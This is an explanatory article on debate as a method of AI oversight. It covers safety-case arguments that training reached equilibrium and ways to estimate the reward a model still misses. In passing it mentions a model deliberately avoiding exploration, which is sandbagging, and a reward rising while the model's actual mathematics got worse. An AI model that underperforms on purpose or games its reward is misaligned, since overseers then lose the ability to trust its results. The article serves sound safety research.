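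In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) also found that cooperating models detected errors better than competing ones. They prove that competitive debate can have equilibria in which the debaters' messages give the judge no information. Their proof treats messages as cheap talk, meaning that a message affects the verdict in the same way whether or not it is true. A defender of debate can reply that debate protocols are designed to end in a claim the judge can check. In their theory, cooperating debaters aim to give the judge as much information as possible about the true answer, but again, a developer could not use this goal as a reward without knowing that answer.

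Some designs let debaters agree without requiring them to share a reward. In the original game, both debaters may defend the same answer, and Irving and colleagues stress that neither has to argue for a falsehood. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tests a similar idea with a critic that first decides whether it agrees with a proposed solution. The judge did just as well after reading only the solution and the critic's opening speech as it did after reading further rebuttals.

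## How could a developer show that a training run came close enough?

No theorem can show that two particular debaters have ended up near equilibrium, so a developer has to argue from evidence about the training run itself. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues is the most explicit attempt to say what that evidence would be. They imagine an AI company that uses two copies of a slightly superhuman system. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection, spends about 12 hours on research that would take humans a week or two, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

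The argument about the copy in the data centre has the four key claims from the first section: debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, the system rarely gives wrong answers in any such equilibrium, online training keeps errors rare while the system is in use, and rare errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues draw this as a diagram in which every line of reasoning should end in a box of evidence. The claim about wrong answers is hard to support because nobody can check the answers directly, so they compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. A proof should show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process. The developer must also show that the process's answers would stay true if the process changed slightly, but the diagram's box for that evidence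 is empty.

But none of this applies to the company's system unless training has reached an equilibrium.

### The claim that training reached equilibrium

The table lists what a developer would have to show. Its last three rows together make up the claim that a local equilibrium is approximately global.

| What the developer must show | Evidence offered | What Buhl and colleagues concede |
|---|---|---|
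| An efficient pair of debaters in equilibrium exists | A mathematical proof about the protocol | In 2025 the proof had not yet appeared |
| Training has settled in a local equilibrium | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable | – |
| Training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | Fast algorithms exist for Stackelberg games written out as a table | Debate is not such a game |
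| Unexplored strategies are the main obstacle | None (the box is blank) | This is mostly a hunch, and they have no good evidence against local minima |
| The debaters have explored enough | An exploration guarantee | Nobody knows how to obtain a robust one |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved existence. Some kind of Stackelberg equilibrium always exists, because a computer stores each weight with limited precision and so can represent only finitely many networks of a given size. Every Alice therefore has a Bob that replies best to her, and some Alice does at least as well against her best-replying Bob as any other Alice does against hers. The proof adds that Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, provided that each claim has few sub-claims. The equilibrium result also assumes that some available Alice can answer nearly every sub-claim she might face. No proof about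 the protocol can establish that, because it depends on what the network has learned.

The evidence that training has settled is easy to collect but weak, since learning can stall and later resume.

Buhl and colleagues describe a difficulty, particular to debate, that could keep training from finding the equilibrium in time. A system may have learned from many examples that a research plan is unpromising without having an explicit argument for that conclusion. Turning that knowledge into a chain of deductions might take a very large tree of arguments, and deeper trees require training to come much closer to equilibrium.

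The most important gap in the argument concerns why training might fail. Buhl and colleagues guess that if it does, it will probably be because the debaters never tried some strategy that would have earned high reward. A model might also avoid exploring on purpose. If the guess is wrong, even complete evidence about exploration would not be enough to show that training worked, since a debater can try a good reply and still fail to learn it. Kenton and colleagues' critic, for example, learned to recognize correct solutions far more easily than it learned to persuade the judge.

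### Exploration guarantees

An exploration guarantee is evidence that a model is not missing high reward from strategies it has not tried. The developer only has to estimate how much more reward the model could earn. Buhl and colleagues consider it a major advantage that this does not require defining or detecting hidden goals.

Showing that a training run came close to the maximum reward is useful only if the reward is right. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, its reward kept rising while its mathematics got worse, so a guarantee that it had found all the available reward would have been a reason for concern.

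"Guarantee" also overstates what researchers have proposed so far. Their proposals are ways to estimate the missing reward, and most can reveal a problem more easily than rule one out.

### Training a new opponent

The most direct check is to freeze one debater and keep training the other. Suppose payoffs run from −1 to 1 and Alice averages 0.10 against Bob at the end of training. The developer freezes Alice, trains Bob for longer, and finds that her average falls to 0.07. Because the game is zero-sum, Bob has gained 0.03 by changing only his own strategy, so the equilibrium error α is at least 0.03.

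This is only a lower bound because α depends on the best reply Bob could adopt, and the developer has found just one better reply. Another might have cut Alice's payoff by 0.3. The search also relies on the kind of training whose success is in doubt, so the new Bob may get stuck where the old one did. In Go, ordinary self-play did not reveal a weakness in KataGo that an attacker trained to beat it later found. A developer can try more starting points, larger networks and attacks suggested by people. Each attempt may raise the lower bound, but an upper bound would require an exact best reply, which researchers can calculate only in small games.

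The test can therefore show clearly that training has failed. For arguments with stability ρ = 4 and depth *d* = 3, the theorem for prover-estimator debate allows an equilibrium error of about 0.000039 if ε is 0.01, so an error of 0.03 is about 770 times too large. If Alice's payoff had not fallen at all, the developer would have learned much less.

Detecting a large error is also far easier than confirming a small one. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, a fall of 0.03 equals two standard errors after about 2,200 debates with each version of Bob. A fall of 0.000039 takes about 1.3 billion debates with each. Using the same questions for both versions would reduce these numbers, but probably not by enough to make the smaller fall easy to detect.

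Buhl and colleagues treat the result as evidence about Alice. If her payoff barely falls, she probably was not neglecting good strategies, since a stronger opponent would probably punish that. But the test directly measures the reward that Bob had missed.

Freezing Bob and training Alice would not measure her missed reward correctly either. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice leads and Bob responds, so each version of Alice should be judged by the reward she earns against Bob's best response to her. A new Alice might beat the frozen Bob with a trick that he would soon learn to counter. The developer would have to retrain Bob every time Alice changed, which amounts to running the debate training again.

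### Sampling many replies

A developer can also compare the debater with best-of-*n* sampling from a model it already trusts. Suppose the trusted model wins 50 per cent of debates when it writes a single reply, and 70 per cent when the developer keeps the best of 16. If the debater still wins only 60 per cent after long training, it is probably missing strategies that a modest search can find.

Choosing the reply with the highest score favors replies that the judge happened to overrate. If 16 replies are equally good but the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.18 too high on average. The developer can correct for this by having the judge score the chosen reply again and using the new score.

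Sampling can also make the missing reward look larger than it is. If a model can only guess between two answers, the better of two guesses is right 75 per cent of the time, but training may not be able to raise a single guess above 50 per cent. Underestimating the missing reward is more dangerous. A debater much more capable than the trusted model can easily match the trusted model's best replies while missing far better ones. And 16 samples will nearly always miss a reply that the trusted model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

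### Predicting what exploration would find

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so a developer could instead train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. This model would learn from many cases in which researchers had explored further and recorded the gain. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests this as a way to spread out the compute that sampling requires.

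A prediction that little reward remains would be reassuring only if the predictor's training cases resembled the present one. The predictor learns from past discoveries, so if every earlier search had missed the same weakness, it would have learned to predict no reward there.

Researchers could test the predictor and the other checks on models deliberately trained to explore badly. A check that missed these models would be of little use. Researchers could put more trust in a check that caught them, though it might still miss a model that explored badly for some other reason.

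### The structure of the weights

Buhl and colleagues expect exploration guarantees to need new methods for examining the network's internals. One candidate is singular learning theory, which studies how the shape of the loss around a network's weights affects what the network learns. Its main measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is low when the weights can change in many ways with little effect on performance. In the theory, a low LLC is a sign of a simple solution.

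*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends this theory to reinforcement learning. It analyses an idealized learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. After *n* episodes, this learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of a quantity that is roughly:

*n* × regret + LLC × ln *n*

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, while a complex one has a regret of 0.02 and an LLC of 50. The learner favours the policy with the lower total. After 1,000 episodes, the totals are 135 for the simple policy and 365 for the complex one, so it favours the simple policy. After 10,000 episodes, they are 1,046 and 661, so it favours the complex one, having switched at about 4,800 episodes. The learner can therefore keep an inferior policy for a long time and then abandon it quickly, as the agent in the paper's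 maze experiment did.

The proof does not cover gradient descent, and it assumes that some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. The evidence that real training behaves similarly comes from that small maze.

Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes a check that the theory might make possible, in which a developer would change the weights slightly, in directions chosen using the theory, and see whether the apparent convergence holds up. Buhl and colleagues suggest a related method, looking for extra training data with an unusually large effect on reward. Finding such data would be a sign that the model had left something unexplored.

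A local measure does not show whether a better minimum exists elsewhere. The toy loss from the first section has one minimum with a loss of 27 and another with a loss of 0, but both are smooth bowls and both have an LLC of exactly one half. Small changes to the weight at the worse minimum would show only that it is stable. Useful checks would need to link the local shape to the strategies available elsewhere, and Pfau says that the field is "pretty far" from such results.

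### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in prover-estimator debate, a developer can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. Honest answers backed by stable arguments earn her a known amount, and if she is often wrong, a good enough Bob can keep her average payoff below that amount.

Their theorem makes this precise. Let *v* be Alice's average payoff, *p* the share of questions she answers correctly, and *m* the opening reward, which is 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For any Alice, some Bob of limited size can hold her payoff to *pm* + η, where η is an allowance that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. If the trained Bob concedes *b* more than that Bob would, then *v* is at most *pm* + η + *b*. Rearranging gives:

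*p* ≥ (*v* − η − *b*)/*m*

With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, *m* is 1/256, or about 0.0039. Suppose Alice earns 97 per cent of *m*, and η and *b* are each 1 per cent of *m*. Then she must answer at least 95 per cent of questions correctly.

This formula does not include Alice's distance from the optimum, so the argument does not have to assume that she is near it. If she is stuck at a local optimum where she often gives wrong answers, a good Bob will keep her payoff low and the developer will see it. The argument also does not have to assume that the two debaters are in equilibrium. The developer can freeze Alice, train Bob against her as hard as possible, and then measure her payoff. Bob faces a fixed opponent at this stage, so the cycling seen in two-player training cannot occur.

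It still has to assume that Bob is close to ideal. Suppose Alice's payoff is high, but a better Bob could cut it by 0.03, as in the earlier example. Then *b* may be nearly eight times *m*, and the formula guarantees nothing about her answers. The best available way to estimate *b* is to keep training Bob, but this gives only a lower bound, so a developer can't tell from a high payoff alone whether Alice is honest or Bob is weak.

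A high enough payoff for Alice is enough to show that Bob is weak. Against a good Bob, she should earn no more than *m* + η, even if she is always right. If she averages 0.02, about five times *m*, Bob must be falling short by about 0.016.

The check has several other conditions:

- The debates must use questions from the same source as those the system will answer in use, because the result is an average over that source.
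- Human judgement in the last round must be reliable. A judge who is biased in Alice's favour could raise her payoff without making her answers any better.
- The developer must measure the payoff very precisely. With the standard deviation of 0.5 assumed above, it takes about 660 million debates to measure it to within 1 per cent of *m*.

A low payoff is harder to interpret. Alice may be giving wrong answers, she may be giving right answers that she can support only with unstable arguments, or she may be unable to answer some sub-claims. A developer who rejects every system with a low payoff will therefore avoid some bad systems, but may also reject some that are mostly right.

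### Progress since 2025

Some recent work tries to make language models explore more. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that it is unclear whether current reinforcement learning achieves all it could, and proposes rewarding behaviour that is new to the model. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) train a model on sets of answers instead of single ones, giving a set a high reward if its answers are accurate as a group and use different lines of reasoning. On several reasoning benchmarks, this increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts and kept its answers more varied.

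Both methods could make an exploration failure less likely, but neither measures how much reward a model is still missing. A developer who used them would have a better training run but not yet an exploration guarantee.

Work on the guarantees themselves still consists mostly of agendas and funding. In May 2025 UK AISI wrote that it needed some reason to believe that converged training implies equilibrium, and that learning theory gives one only when everything is convex. Its later list of open research problems for outside applicants includes best-of-*n* comparisons, exploration predictors and frozen opponents. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* adds the questions of whether theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could guarantee that debate converges to an honest equilibrium.

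Funding for such questions has grown quickly. UK AISI and its partners raised £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The projects cover learning theory, among other fields.

In 2026 Irving, Pfau and others from UK AISI founded a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of its first grant is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs.

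One of Resolution's research aims is to find out which equilibria training can reach. Its founders write that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria. They say that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that they do not intend to prove any for the latter. They plan instead to prove guarantees that depend on assumptions about training, and to change how developers train models so that those assumptions are closer to true.
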